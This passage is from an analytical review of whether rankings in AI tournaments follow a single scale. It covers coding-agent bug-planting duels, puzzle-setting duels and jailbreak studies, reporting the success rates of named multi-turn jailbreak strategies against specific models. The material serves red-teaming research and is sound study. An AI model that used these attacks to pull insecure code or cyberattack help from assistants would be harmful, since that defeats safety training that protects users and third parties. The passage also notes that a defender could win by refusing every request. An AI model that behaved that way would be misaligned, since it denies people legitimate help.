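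For evidence on strategies that do try to win, they examined nine games. Eight were versions of board games: tic-tac-toe, a variant of it in which making a line loses, Connect Four, Hex, and Go and Quoridor on two small boards each. They built about 1,000 playing programs for each of these eight. The ninth was StarCraft II, for which they used the results of games between 900 AlphaStar agents.

The researchers measured cycling with Nash clustering, which starts by finding a Nash equilibrium. In these games, that is a random mixture of strategies that no single strategy can beat on average. The strategies in the mixture form the top cluster. The researchers removed them, found the equilibrium of the remaining strategies, and repeated this until none were left. If the strategies have a clear order, each cluster contains one strategy, whereas rock, paper and scissors form one cluster of three.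 In all nine games, the largest clusters were near the middle of the skill range.

Some of that shape comes from how the researchers chose the programs. Most were search programs that looked up to nine moves ahead, in 50 copies with different random seeds. In one version, a program moved at random if its search didn't reach the end of the game. The seeds largely decide who wins between two such copies, so each result is close to a coin flip, and about a quarter of the triples with clear winners should form cycles. A tic-tac-toe program that looks nine moves ahead searches the whole game and never uses its seed, so its copies all play alike, and the researchers removed the duplicates. Randomness was therefore greatest among the shallow programs, which rank between perfect winners and perfect losers.

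Czarnecki and colleagues partly answer this objection with an artificial game small enough that they could include all 161 strategies, and the spinning top still appeared. In another check, however, random noise alone made the clusters much larger when they added it to results generated from Elo ratings. They also warn that the StarCraft result describes AlphaStar's training and not necessarily StarCraft itself. Its developers trained each new agent to beat earlier ones, so the earliest agents lose to nearly all the others.

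### Human players

In *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) looked for the same shape in human games, since people may play differently from search programs. They drew on databases of over a billion games from two websites, Lichess and the Free Internet Chess Server, and sampled 120,000 games for each month of Lichess play. They treated each narrow band of Elo ratings as one player and filled in a matrix of average results between bands. In every year from 2013 to 2020, both the Nash clusters and the number of three-way cycles peaked at ratings between 1300 and 1700. Most players on these sites have ratings in that range, and the researchers suggest that the many counter-strategies there are one reason people get stuck.

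Cycle counts would tend to peak in the middle of the rankings even if style had nothing to do with it, so a peak there is weaker evidence for the role of style than it seems. A player in a three-way cycle beats one of the other two members and loses to the other, so the number of these cycles a player is in can't exceed their wins multiplied by their losses. In a field of 100, a player who beats 95 opponents and loses to 4 can be in at most 380 cycles, while one who beats 50 and loses to 49 can be in up to 2,450.

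Luck is a bigger problem with rating bands, because neighbouring bands are almost equally strong. By Elo's formula, players ten points apart should split their games 51.4% to 48.6%, and it takes more than 9,000 games to tell that reliably from an even split. A year's Lichess sample has 1.44 million games, enough for about 150 such pairings, but some clusters contained around 50 bands, which have 1,225 pairings between them. Sanjaya and colleagues count any positive average as a win, however small, so luck would decide many of the results between neighbours. Where two bands had no games in the sample, they used Elo's prediction, and predictions from a single scale can't form a cycle. These gaps were probably most common at the highest and lowest ratings, where few people play, so cycles would look rarer there and the spinning top would look narrower at its ends.

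A band also mixes thousands of players with different styles. If some do well against attacking play and others against defensive play, the band's average may hide this difference. Sanjaya and colleagues' data are therefore better suited to describing rating levels than to finding individuals who beat one another in a cycle.

*JiangJun* (2023), a paper about an AI system for Xiangqi (Chinese chess), reports the same shape in just over 10,000 human games, again with the largest clusters at middle ratings. The estimates for each pairing must be far noisier than in chess because there are so few games. Tang and colleagues (2025) tested directly for the effects of particular pairings, as described in the previous section.

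### CodeClash, a contest between language models

In *CodeClash* (2025), Yang, Lieret and colleagues had eight language models write programs that play games against each other. In each tournament, two models compete over 15 rounds and can revise their code between rounds. There are six games, called arenas. In BattleSnake the programs steer snakes around a grid, and in Core War they try to disable each other inside a shared memory. Halite is about capturing territory, RoboCode is a tank battle, RobotRumble pits teams of robots against each other, and the sixth game is poker. Every pair of models played ten tournaments in each arena, for a total of 1,680.

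A single Elo fit to all the tournaments ranks Claude Sonnet 4.5 first at 1389, GPT-5 second at 1360 and o3 third at 1343, with error margins of 17 or 18 points. To test how stable the ranking was, Yang and colleagues drew 1,000 new samples from the tournaments, with repeats allowed, and refitted the ratings each time. Pairs of models kept their order 98.3% of the time, and the top model stayed first in 90% of samples. When they instead simulated 1,000 sets of results from the fitted Bradley-Terry model, the figures were 97.8% and 84%.

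High agreement of this kind doesn't rule out cycles. In the example matrix, the four entrants form a cycle, but with 100 games per pairing, resampling would still put A1 above A2 about 99% of the time because A1 has the better average. If the real results contained many more cycles than results simulated from the fitted model, that would be evidence against a single ranking.

CodeClash is slightly too small for this comparison to detect modest cycles reliably. Detecting a three-way cycle with 80% power takes about 67 tournaments per pairing if each model beats the next 60% of the time. CodeClash has 60 per pairing across all arenas combined. A single arena has only ten, enough to detect a cycle only if each win rate is close to 80%.

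Combining arenas can also create a cycle that no single arena contains. Suppose three models rank A, B, C from best to worst in one arena, B, C, A in another and C, A, B in a third, and the better model always wins. A beats B in two of the three arenas, B beats C in two, and C beats A in two. This problem is familiar from elections, which is one reason Lanctot and colleagues treat tasks as voters. Anyone who finds a cycle in combined results should therefore check whether it also exists within a single arena.

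CodeClash has clear rank reversals between arenas. Claude Sonnet 4.5 leads GPT-5 by 442 Elo points in Core War but trails it by 351 in poker. GPT-5 mini is last of the eight models in Core War and second in poker. The error margins on these ratings are between 43 and 73 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the reversals. A model's overall rating is therefore a poor guide to its strength in poker.

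The order in which models rank may depend on their opponents as well as on the game. Yang and colleagues also had four of the models climb a ladder of human-written programs, starting with the weakest and moving up after each success. On the Core War ladder, GPT-5 mini beat the program ranked 260th out of 264, counting up from the weakest, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 got only as far as the 205th. Against other models, Sonnet's Core War rating is 715 points higher than GPT-5 mini's, which implies that Sonnet would win 98% of their tournaments. Yang and colleagues describe the ladder's rankings as broadly consistent with the main leaderboard, but these two models are in the opposite order. The ladder also has a different format, with seven rounds per match, opponents whose code never changes, and a score taken from the best of five attempts. The reversal could come from the format, the opponents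 or both.

Counting each round of a CodeClash tournament as a separate game can also mislead, because the rounds' results seem to be related. Sonnet wins 71% of rounds overall but fewer than a third of the rounds that follow a loss. One side often wins nearly all of a tournament's 15 rounds, which would be rare if the rounds were independent. Yang and colleagues therefore fit their ratings to the results of tournaments rather than individual rounds. If all 15 rounds always went the same way, counting them separately would make standard errors almost four times too small, and cycles produced by chance would look significant. The same problem arises when one attacker makes repeated attempts on one defender and learns from its failures.

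### From games to attackers and defenders

The spinning-top studies cover symmetric games, in which both players choose from the same strategies. Chess gives White the first move, so the researchers combined two games with the colours swapped into one contest. An organiser can do the same with attack and defence, as SWE-Duel does. Combining the roles hides any net advantage, as the previous section explained, and can also hide a four-cycle. Suppose one participant enters A1 and D1 from the example matrix and another enters A2 and D2. Only A1 against D2 and A2 against D1 are played, so the second participant comes out slightly ahead and the cycle doesn't appear in the results.

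When attackers and defenders are separate roles, "middling skill" has no obvious meaning, because an attacker can be average among attackers and still beat every defender in the tournament. Such an attacker can't be part of a four-cycle, since every entrant in one wins one pairing and loses another. Four-cycles therefore need attackers and defenders who are fairly evenly matched. In a tournament where attackers almost always fail, cycles will be rare at every level of skill, and an analyst would do better to look for rank reversals.

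The proof that long cycles exist carries over from chess to attacker-defender games. If attackers and defenders can recognise each other from their early moves and lose on purpose, they can produce any results matrix. As with chess, we can learn little from this about serious players.

There is less reason to expect cycles to disappear among the most skilled attackers and defenders than among the most skilled board-game players. In the board games that Czarnecki and colleagues tested, both players see the whole position, and a perfect strategy exists that no opponent can beat over a pair of games with sides swapped. As players improve, they can get closer to that strategy, and style matters less. Security often involves hidden choices, as in the game of Blotto, where two players secretly divide a fixed number of units among several fields and each field goes to whoever placed more units there.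 Any fixed division loses to some other one. Czarnecki and colleagues included Blotto as a counterexample, and its clusters kept growing towards the highest skill levels. A simple form of poker appeared to behave the same way. A company that has to split its budget between login codes and attachment scanning, without knowing which attack is coming, is in a position much more like Blotto than Go.

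Even Go may have more cycles involving the strongest programs than it appears to. Programs trained specifically to beat superhuman Go systems have done so while playing badly by ordinary standards, and a sample of programs built to play well would not have included them.

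## What have tournaments between attacking and defending language-model agents shown?

Two tournaments from 2026 report attacking and defending results separately, which shows what a single rating leaves out. In SWE-Duel, coding agents hide bugs for one another to find, and in *The Token Games*, language models set one another puzzles. The one cycle reported in SWE-Duel is probably due to luck, but the puzzle results include a rank reversal that luck can't explain.

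### How SWE-Duel works

A participant in SWE-Duel is a language model combined with a harness, the software that gives the model its tools and runs its commands. Minn and colleagues entered nine models with a minimal harness called mini-swe-agent. They entered two of these models a second time with the developer's own harness, GPT-5.5 with Codex CLI and Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude Code. The 11 participants worked on 15 open-source repositories in five programming languages.

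The attacker, Red, works in separate sessions, with no memory carried between them, to write the feature, to plant the bug and write its sealed test, and to review the code and confirm that it can repair the bug. In one task for SQLAlchemy, a Python database library, the new feature looks up a stored value and creates one if it is missing. The bug makes the feature treat a stored "None" as a missing value, so it can overwrite valid data.

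The attacker, Red, has five attempts to produce a valid task for each repository. If all five fail, every opponent gets a free win on that repository. Turns in which the defender, Blue, reviews a task are called contested.

Each side attacks once per repository, so a match has 30 turns. Ten participants all played one another. Gemini 3.1 Pro joined later and played five of them, bringing the total to 50 matches and 1,500 turns. The Bradley-Terry ratings use only the result of each match and count a draw as half a win.

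*SwingArena* (2026), an earlier coding contest, pairs models that submit patches with models that write tests for those patches, but takes its tasks from a fixed pool of human-written issues. In SWE-Duel the attackers write the tasks, so better attackers can make the contest harder. The self-review limits this, because Red can't use a bug that it fails to find itself.

### Different leaders in each role

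The table gives win rates on contested turns only. Participants without a named harness used mini-swe-agent.

| Participant | Match rating | Valid tasks (of 15) | Red wins | Blue wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Codex CLI | +2.82 | 13 | 13.1% | 98.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +2.46 | 15 | 27.3% | 85.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | +2.13 | 13 | 12.0% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | +1.82 | 13 | 17.9% | 88.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | +1.50 | 15 | 18.5% | 89.9% |
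| GLM-5.2 | +1.19 | 13 | 17.1% | 87.4% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | +0.49 | 15 | 13.3% | 89.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code | −1.41 | 15 | 7.3% | 83.9% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | −2.60 | 7 | 14.3% | 75.6% |
| MiniMax M3 | −3.86 | 5 | 6.0% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −4.55 | 10 | 4.2% | 61.8% |

GPT-5.5 with Codex lost only 2 of its 120 contested reviews. Opus with mini-swe-agent was the best attacker but ranked seventh as a defender. It dropped to eighth when Minn and colleagues fit a two-role model, which gives each agent separate attacker and defender scores. One reason is that no agent reviews its own tasks, so Opus never reviewed the hardest set in the tournament, which was its own.

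The gap between the two as defenders is well supported, since the 95% intervals for their defender scores don't overlap. Opus's lead as an attacker is less certain, because its 41 wins came from at most 15 tasks, each of which went to all ten of its opponents.

The participants' attack and defense win rates have a rank correlation of about 0.37, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. With 11 participants, that estimate is too imprecise to show whether good defenders tend to be good attackers, but participants who ranked high in one role did not always rank high in the other.

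### Every attacker against the same defender

An attacker's win rate depends partly on which defenders it meets. Minn and colleagues therefore looked at how one mid-ranking defender, GLM-5.2 with mini-swe-agent, did on all 134 valid tasks, and found that it failed on 15. The attackers' win rates against GLM-5.2 had a rank correlation of 0.66 with their tournament win rates, and Opus came first on both measures.

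Kimi's tasks had the largest drop in win rate, from 21 of 117 contested turns in the tournament (17.9%) to none of 13 against GLM-5.2. Minn and colleagues conclude that Kimi's wins came from the weaknesses of particular opponents, which would be a matchup effect.

Thirteen turns are too few to support that conclusion. The 95% confidence interval for 0 wins out of 13 is 0 to 22.8%, which includes 17.9%. An attacker that beat every defender 17.9% of the time would still lose 13 turns in a row about 8% of the time, if its tasks were all equally hard. The tournament had 100 attacker-defender pairings, so several attackers should go winless against a defender by chance. GLM-5.2's own tasks, for example, won 20 of 117 contested turns overall but none of 13 against DeepSeek.

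The check also reuses much of the tournament's data. In its matches, GLM-5.2 had already reviewed 111 of the 134 tasks, including all of Kimi's, and Minn and colleagues kept those results. Kimi's 21 wins in 117 turns therefore include its 0 wins in 13 turns against GLM-5.2, and all 21 came from the 104 turns against its other eight opponents.

Comparing Kimi with Qwen tests more directly for a matchup effect. Qwen's tasks won 3 of 15 turns against GLM-5.2 and 15 of 120 against the other defenders. Kimi's tasks won no turns against GLM-5.2 but did better than Qwen's against the rest (20.2% to 12.5%), which looks like a rank reversal. However, luck could easily explain the pattern, because the sum of four log-odds that tests for matchup effects is 2.6 in size, after the usual correction for a zero count, with a standard error of 1.6.

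### Why the ranking is fragile

Opus with mini-swe-agent won 174 of its 300 turns, free wins included, while GPT-5.5 with Codex won 165. GPT-5.5 still has the top rating because it lost one match and Opus lost two, and the rating counts a narrow match win the same as a wide one. Kimi ranks above DeepSeek for a similar reason, although DeepSeek has the better win rate as both attacker and defender.

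When Minn and colleagues rated individual turns instead of matches, Opus came first and GPT-5.5 with Codex fourth. When they also removed the free wins, GPT-5.5 with mini-swe-agent came first, Opus dropped to fifth, and Nemotron rose from ninth to third. Nemotron had produced only seven valid tasks, so each opponent had received eight free wins against it. Free wins should count when rating how much of a threat an attacker is, since one that often fails to produce a working attack is less of a threat, but not when rating how well it hides the bugs it does plant.

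Removing the free wins changes the defenders' overall lead far less than it changes the ranking. Blue, the defending side, won 87.9% of all turns and 85.1% of contested ones.

Nemotron's third place is doubtful because nine of its ten contested wins came from a single task. In that task, a new feature let websites exempt some addresses from a Go library's check for forged requests. The feature's documentation and visible tests disagreed about which addresses to exempt, and the buggy code matched the tests. Eight of the nine defenders that lost had noticed the relevant condition, but five of them reported the disagreement as a minor documentation error. Only GPT-5.5 with Codex fixed the bug. The task mostly tested how a reviewer resolves a contradiction, and Nemotron's nine wins are closer to one piece of evidence than to nine. When Minn and colleagues resampled whole tasks to account for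 this, the 95% interval for Nemotron's contested Red win rate ran from 0 to 45%.

Sealed tests can also reject valid repairs. Minn and colleagues checked 50 of the 158 turns that Blue lost only because of those tests. Blue's repair was valid in three of them and unclear in two. An error rate of about 6% has little effect on the average, but one extra point can turn a draw into a win.

No two adjacent agents in the match ranking differ reliably. The 95% interval for GPT-5.5 with Codex runs from first to fifth place, and the interval for Opus runs from first to sixth. The ratings do separate the top six agents from the bottom four, and the two groups' intervals barely overlap.

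### A cycle between harnesses

Minn and colleagues found a three-way cycle in a smaller tournament comparing harnesses. DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.7 Code each played against themselves under different harnesses, for a total of 90 turns per pair of harnesses. Claude Code beat Codex CLI 46–44, Codex CLI beat mini-swe-agent 46–44, and mini-swe-agent beat Claude Code 49–41.

Minn and colleagues attribute the cycle to noise, and the 95% intervals support this explanation. The interval for each two-point lead runs from a 16-point deficit to a lead of at least 20 points, and the interval for the eight-point lead extends down to a 12-point deficit. Judging by the width of these intervals, establishing a lead as small as 46–44 would take more than 100 times as many turns. The cycle may also come from adding up the results of three models, just as adding up results across CodeClash's arenas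 can produce a cycle.

The choice of harness may still matter a great deal for a particular model. In the main tournament, Opus won 27.3% of its contested attacks with mini-swe-agent and 7.3% with Claude Code, while GPT-5.5 did about equally well with either of its harnesses. Each Opus figure is based on 15 tasks, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but any attack rate quoted for Opus from this tournament should still be accompanied by the harness used.

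### Results for each pairing

Attackers seldom win in SWE-Duel, so rank reversals are a more realistic target than four-cycles. Minn and colleagues publish a matrix of attackers' wins for each pairing, and their software prints one alongside the ratings. However, each cell covers only 15 scheduled turns, and they warn against treating the percentages as precise. With so few turns, an analyst would have an 80% chance of detecting a matchup effect only if one attacker had win rates of roughly 45% against one defender and 10% against another, and a second attacker had the reverse.

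A separate experiment used attackers that differed more in strength. GLM-5.1, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, successive versions of one model, each wrote tasks for the other two, and DeepSeek V4 Pro reviewed all the tasks. The table shows the attackers' wins.

| Attacker | Against GLM-5.1 | Against GLM-5.2 | Against GLM-5.3 | Against DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | – | 0 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
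| GLM-5.2 | 1 of 13 | – | 1 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GLM-5.3 | 7 of 14 | 4 of 14 | – | 6 of 14 |

GLM-5.3 did better than GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 against every defender they had in common. Against DeepSeek it won 6 of 14 turns, while the two older versions together won 1 of 25 (p = 0.005). Its choice of bugs doesn't seem to explain the difference, because when only security bugs are counted, GLM-5.3 beat DeepSeek with five of seven and the older versions beat it with none of six. A single rating scale would rank GLM-5.3 first of the three whichever shared defender an organiser used, though the counts are too small to separate GLM-5.1 from GLM-5.2.

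### Setting and solving puzzles

*The Token Games* has much more data for each pairing. In a duel, two models take turns setting puzzles for each other. Each puzzle is a short Python function that returns True when given a correct answer. If the setter can't supply a correct answer, the solver gets a point. If the setter's answer is correct and the solver fails, the setter gets the point. If both succeed, neither gets a point. Grok 4.20 failed to solve one of GPT-5.4's puzzles, which amounted to factoring a very large number. Eighteen models played 918 duels of 14 rounds each, so every model set every opponent 42 puzzles.

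Skill in the two roles went together more closely than in SWE-Duel, with a rank correlation of 0.81. GPT-5.4 led in both. Some models had much more uneven results:

| Model | Valid puzzles solved | Rounds won as setter | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% (1st) | 60.4% (1st) | 1746 (1st) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.7% (8th) | 33.8% (3rd) | 1311 (4th) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69.5% (15th) | 1.8% (16th) | 1000 (11th) |
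| GPT-5.5, low effort | 89.3% (5th) | 9.5% (12th) | 739 (14th) |

Claude Haiku 4.5 is rated 261 points above GPT-5.5 at low reasoning effort, although it was worse at both solving puzzles and stumping opponents. The reason is the rule on invalid puzzles, under which a model concedes a point when it gets the answer to its own puzzle wrong. GPT-5.5 at low effort did this in 66% of the puzzles it set, and Haiku did it in 3%. The rule is reasonable, since setting a puzzle includes knowing the answer, but it makes the rating depend heavily on how often a model makes this mistake. Free wins have a similar effect in SWE-Duel.

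The number of rounds also matters. Setters see how earlier rounds went, and their puzzles get harder as the duel goes on. Opponents solved 84% of the valid puzzles in the first round and 74% in the last.

Luck affected some individual results. Each pairing, with a given model setting first, was played three times, and in 17.6% of cases each model won at least once. The full rankings from the three repetitions were still very similar, with a correlation of 0.95. SWE-Duel played only one match per pair, so its results don't directly show how often a rematch would have reversed the result.

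### A rank reversal that luck doesn't explain

After the duels, GPT-5.4 Nano, Qwen 3.8 27B and Grok 4 Fast attempted nearly all the valid puzzles. Grok had also played in the tournament. The setters' average success against these three solvers had a rank correlation of 0.99 with their success in the duels. *The Token Games* takes this as evidence that the duels measured how hard the puzzles were rather than the quirks of particular opponents.

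That is a fair reading of the overall order, but not of every pair of setters. The next table shows how often each solver failed puzzles from two of the setters.

| Setter | GPT-5.4 Nano | Qwen 3.8 27B | Grok 4 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (688 puzzles) | 25% | 24% | 51% |
| GPT-5.5, low effort (240 puzzles) | 13% | 36% | 76% |

Opus's puzzles were harder for GPT-5.4 Nano, while GPT-5.5's were harder for Qwen and Grok. For Nano and Grok, the sum of four log-odds is 1.93 with a standard error of 0.27, about seven standard errors from zero. This block stands out partly because it is among the most extreme of the 459 blocks of two setters and two solvers in the full results, but a gap of seven standard errors is far too large to explain by chance, even among 459 blocks.

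Across all its duels, *The Token Games* found no advantage for models solving puzzles set by a model from the same company. This makes it less likely that GPT-5.4 Nano benefited from familiarity with GPT-5.5's puzzles because both models come from OpenAI. The two setters may also tend to set different kinds of puzzle, since the 18 models varied widely in the topics they chose.

Rank correlation can be high despite a reversal like this. The best setter defeated the three solvers 77% of the time on average, and the worst did so 4% of the time, so most pairs of setters are far enough apart to keep their order whichever solver they face. Reversals are more likely among setters with similar averages.

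The same results contain no four-cycle at a cut-off of one half. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 at full effort defeated all three solvers more than half the time, four other setters defeated only Grok, and the remaining twelve defeated none. This is the nested pattern, which fits a single order. Checking only for cycles would therefore miss that the harder set of puzzles can depend on the solver. Opus's puzzles were harder than those of GPT-5.5 at low effort when GPT-5.4 Nano was the solver, but easier when Grok was.

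## Do attacks on AI models beat some defences and fail against others?

They do, but a wide gap in one attack's success rates does not show that the particular pairing of attack and defence matters, because one model may simply have a stronger defence than another. Showing such a matchup effect requires comparing attacks, for example by finding two whose ranking by success rate reverses when the model changes. Most of the evidence concerns jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model do something its developers trained it to refuse.

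### The Amazon Nova AI Challenge

*Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (Sahai, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that Amazon ran between ten university teams. Five teams built automated attackers, and the other five built coding assistants to resist them. The assistants all started from the same model, and the attackers could reach them only through conversation. In each tournament every attacker met every defender, which made 25 match-ups. Each match-up consisted of 200 conversations of up to five prompts and five replies. An attacker won a conversation if the assistant wrote Python code with a security flaw or helped with a cyberattack. A code-analysis program looked for flaws, and if it found none, three human experts voted on whether the assistant had helped with an attack.

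The organisers ranked attackers by their average success over the five defenders, and defenders by their average over the five attackers. They lowered an attacker's score if its successful attacks resembled one another, and a defender's score if its assistant had become less useful. Without the second correction, a defender could have won by refusing every request. After these corrections, the two sides' scores no longer add up to 100%, so they can't be turned into a net advantage. Sahai and colleagues did not rank attackers against defenders. Amazon's *Call for Proposals* for the second year gives usefulness more weight, and scores attacking teams partly on the software their simulated ordinary users manage to build.

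### RedTWIZ's uneven results

*RedTWIZ* (Horal, Pina and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the five attackers, which SiliconANGLE (2025) lists among the runners-up. In the second tournament, this attacker won 66% of its conversations with one defender and 15.5% with another. The table shows its four main strategies, with the number of attempts in brackets. In "coding escalation", a conversation starts with a harmless coding request and becomes more malicious. Red-DAT uses a small trained network to steer an attacking model from turn to turn.

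| Strategy | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Defender 3 | Defender 4 | Defender 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code translation | 43.5% (69) | 16.2% (74) | 63% (127) | 76.7% (73) | 20% (45) |
| Code completion | 0% (2) | 28.6% (42) | 25.8% (31) | 54% (37) | 17.4% (69) |
| Coding escalation | 25.2% (111) | 21.8% (32) | 16.7% (42) | 54% (37) | 12.2% (74) |
| Red-DAT | – | 28.5% (49) | – | 66.7% (48) | 8.3% (12) |
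| All strategies | 30% (200) | 23.5% (200) | 47.5% (200) | 66% (200) | 15.5% (200) |

The range in Red-DAT's success rate, from 66.7% to 8.3%, is weak evidence that the attack is specialised. All four strategies did much better against Defender 4 than against Defender 5, and code translation did better than Red-DAT against both, so the ranking of these two strategies did not reverse. The sum of four log-odds that tests for a matchup effect is only 0.5, with a standard error of 1.2. The 8.3% is also based on one success in twelve attempts, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.2% to 38%.

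A better candidate is the pair of code translation and code completion. Completion did better against Defender 2 (28.6% to 16.2%), and translation did much better against Defender 3 (63% to 25.8%). The two differences in log-odds sum to 2.3, with a standard error of 0.65. Chance would seldom produce a sum that large, even among the forty or so blocks in the table. The evidence for a reversal is weaker than the evidence for a matchup effect, because completion's lead against Defender 2 could easily be luck (p ≈ 0.1).

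Even this result is hard to trust, because RedTWIZ chose which strategies to use against which defender. Before the scored round, it had 200 unscored conversations with each defender. Its planner then favoured strategies that had worked against that defender, with a bonus for those it had rarely tried. Under such a rule, a strategy that fails by chance in its first few attempts is tried less often afterwards, so success rates based on few attempts tend to be too low. The overall figures of 66% and 15.5% also come from different mixes of attacks. To compare strategies fairly, an organiser would have to assign them at random or in equal numbers.

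### Attacks written in advance

Horal and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison outside the tournament. They tested two strategies, coding escalation and escalation from harmless questions about security, on three general-purpose models. They wrote all the prompts in advance, so the attacks couldn't adapt to a model's replies.

| Strategy | Llama 3.1 8B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | Amazon Nova Pro |
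|---|---|---|---|
| Coding escalation | 57.5% | 31.5% | 77.5% |
| Security escalation | 85.0% | 53.0% | 44.5% |

Security escalation worked better against Llama and Claude, and coding escalation worked better against Nova Pro. The percentages are multiples of 0.5, which suggests 200 conversations per cell. If so, the sum of log-odds for Llama and Nova Pro has a magnitude of 2.9 and a standard error of 0.33, which puts it nearly nine standard errors from zero.

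If an attack beats a model by succeeding in more than 50% of conversations and loses to it otherwise, the results for Claude and Nova Pro also form a four-cycle. Coding escalation beats Nova Pro, Nova Pro beats security escalation, security escalation beats Claude, and Claude beats coding escalation. But two of these wins are narrow, at 53.0% and 44.5%, and with 200 conversations per pairing of attack and model, neither figure is clearly different from 50%. The cycle is therefore not well supported, although the rank reversal is.

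The automated judges that scored these conversations make mistakes. In a separate test, the judge for malicious code missed a quarter of the cases it should have caught. If a judge missed the same share of successes for every model, all the rates in a row would be lower, but the models would stay in the same order. Nova Pro was an easier target than Llama for one strategy and a harder one for the other. Judging errors could explain this reversal only if they depended on which model wrote the reply.

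### The case for a single scale

The largest of these studies, *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025), found a much simpler pattern. ("Red-teaming" means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) It tested more than 600 pairs of models, with 22 attackers and 29 targets. The researchers used four published methods in which one language model writes jailbreaks for another, with up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests. The requests came from HarmBench (2024), an early attempt to standardise such tests. HarmBench supplies a fixed list of requests and a model that judges the answers. For each pair, the researchers kept the success rate of the most successful method.

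They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, and defined the capability gap as the log-odds of the attacker's exam score minus the log-odds of the target's. For each target they then fitted

log-odds of success = k × capability gap + b

where k is the steepness of the curve and b sets the success rate when attacker and target have equal scores. Plotted as a success rate, the curve is S-shaped. At the median values, k = 1.73 and b = −0.79, an attacker succeeds on 31% of requests against a target with the same exam score. If the attacker scores 50% on the exam and the target scores 73%, success falls to about 7%. If their scores are swapped, it rises to about 72%.

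The fitted curves are not additive, because k ranges from 0.92 for OpenAI's o3-mini to 2.31 for a small Qwen model. If k were the same for every target, this would be the additive model from the earlier sections, with exam scores in place of fitted ratings. But all the curves slope upwards, so a more capable attacker is predicted to do better against every target. Attackers therefore have a single order, as in the "one order, not additive" matrix of the first section, and the fitted curves allow no four-cycle at any cut-off.

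The data support much of this. An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its exam score, with a rank correlation above 0.84. After the researchers left out four models, a target's exam score explained 83% of the variation in the highest success rate any attacker achieved against it. The curves they fitted separately to each target explained, on average, 64% of the variation in log-odds.

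### What the capability gap leaves out

The four exceptions are the three Llama 2 models and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, all of which were much harder to jailbreak than their exam scores predicted. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that safety training made them harder to jailbreak. Llama 2 models are known for refusing even harmless requests, and the developers of Llama 3 8B appear to have trained it on attacks. Later Llama models are close to the general trend.

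These exceptions are evidence against using exam scores to measure defensive strength, but not against rating defenders on a single scale. A target that resists every attacker more than expected has a higher defender score. The differences in b are large. An attacker with the same exam score as its target has a fitted success rate of 1.6% against Llama 2 7B and 95% against Qwen2.5 32B. Rating each target from its results would capture this difference without matchup effects.

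The variation that the curves don't explain is just as ambiguous. Some of it is luck, since a success rate near one half measured over 50 requests has a standard error of seven percentage points. Some of it arises because certain models attack better or worse than their exam scores suggest, which a separate attacker score would also capture. Only the remainder could be matchup effects, which an analyst could check for with a Bradley-Terry fit and the whole-matrix test described earlier.

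The curves also fit some of the strongest targets poorly. They explained 29% of the variation in success rates (rather than log-odds) for o3 and 31% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with about 80% for most of the Qwen models. Every attacker in the study was less capable than these two targets, so success rates were low and there was less variation to explain. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the study can't show whether the pattern holds for attackers as capable as the newest targets.

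A more serious objection is that keeping only the best of four methods hides differences between them. PAIR and TAP did better overall than Crescendo and PAP, but Crescendo and PAP had higher success rates against the more robust targets. This rank reversal disappears from the results when each attacker gets credit for whichever method worked best on each target. A real attacker who can try all four methods would get the same benefit, so the combined figure is a reasonable measure of the threat to a target, though a poor guide to which method a defender should test against.

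Horal and colleagues quote a similar reversal for two attack methods against two Llama models. GCG, which searches for strings of text that break a model's refusals, succeeded 34.5% of the time against Llama 3.1 8B and 17% against Llama 3.3 70B. PAIR succeeded 18.7% of the time against the 8B model and 36% against the 70B model. They attribute these figures to HarmBench, but HarmBench came out before either model existed, so their origin is unclear.

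Attack success also depends on the choice of requests. When Panfilov and colleagues repeated PAIR with 50 requests from a different collection, every attacker succeeded more often, although the trend with capability remained. The attackers' average success rate over the whole matrix can therefore rise without any change to an attacker or a defender.

### How well attacks carry over to other models

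If results followed a single scale, an attack that worked against a hard target would work at least as well against easier ones. RedTWIZ partly tests this. Horal and colleagues built five suites of attacks with an automated search that rewrote prompts, tried them on one model and kept those that a scoring model rated most harmful. They then ran the suites unchanged against three models.

| Suite | Developed against | Llama 3.1 8B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | Amazon Nova Pro |
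|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Llama 3.1 8B | 73.7% | 12.4% | 52.7% |
| B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 71.7% | 26.0% | 63.9% |
| C | Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 78.3% | 33.5% | 57.9% |
| D | Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 84.0% | 45.0% | 76.3% |
| E | Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 89.1% | 50.7% | 86.3% |

The four suites developed against Claude all worked far better against the other two models than against Claude. Suite A, developed against Llama, succeeded 73.7% of the time against Llama but only 12.4% against Claude. Attacks carried over from the hard target to the easy ones much better than in the other direction, which is what a single scale predicts. The comparison isn't clean, because suite A also used a different scoring model from B and C, and a different rewriting model from D and E.

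The order of the suites is also mostly stable. Suite E came first and suite D second against all three models. Suite C ranked above B against Llama and Claude but below it against Nova Pro. The percentages are consistent with about 220 attacks per suite, few enough that B's six-point lead against Nova Pro could be luck. These suites therefore give much weaker evidence of rank reversal than the coding and security strategies, probably because the same kind of search produced all five suites, whereas the two strategies involve different requests.

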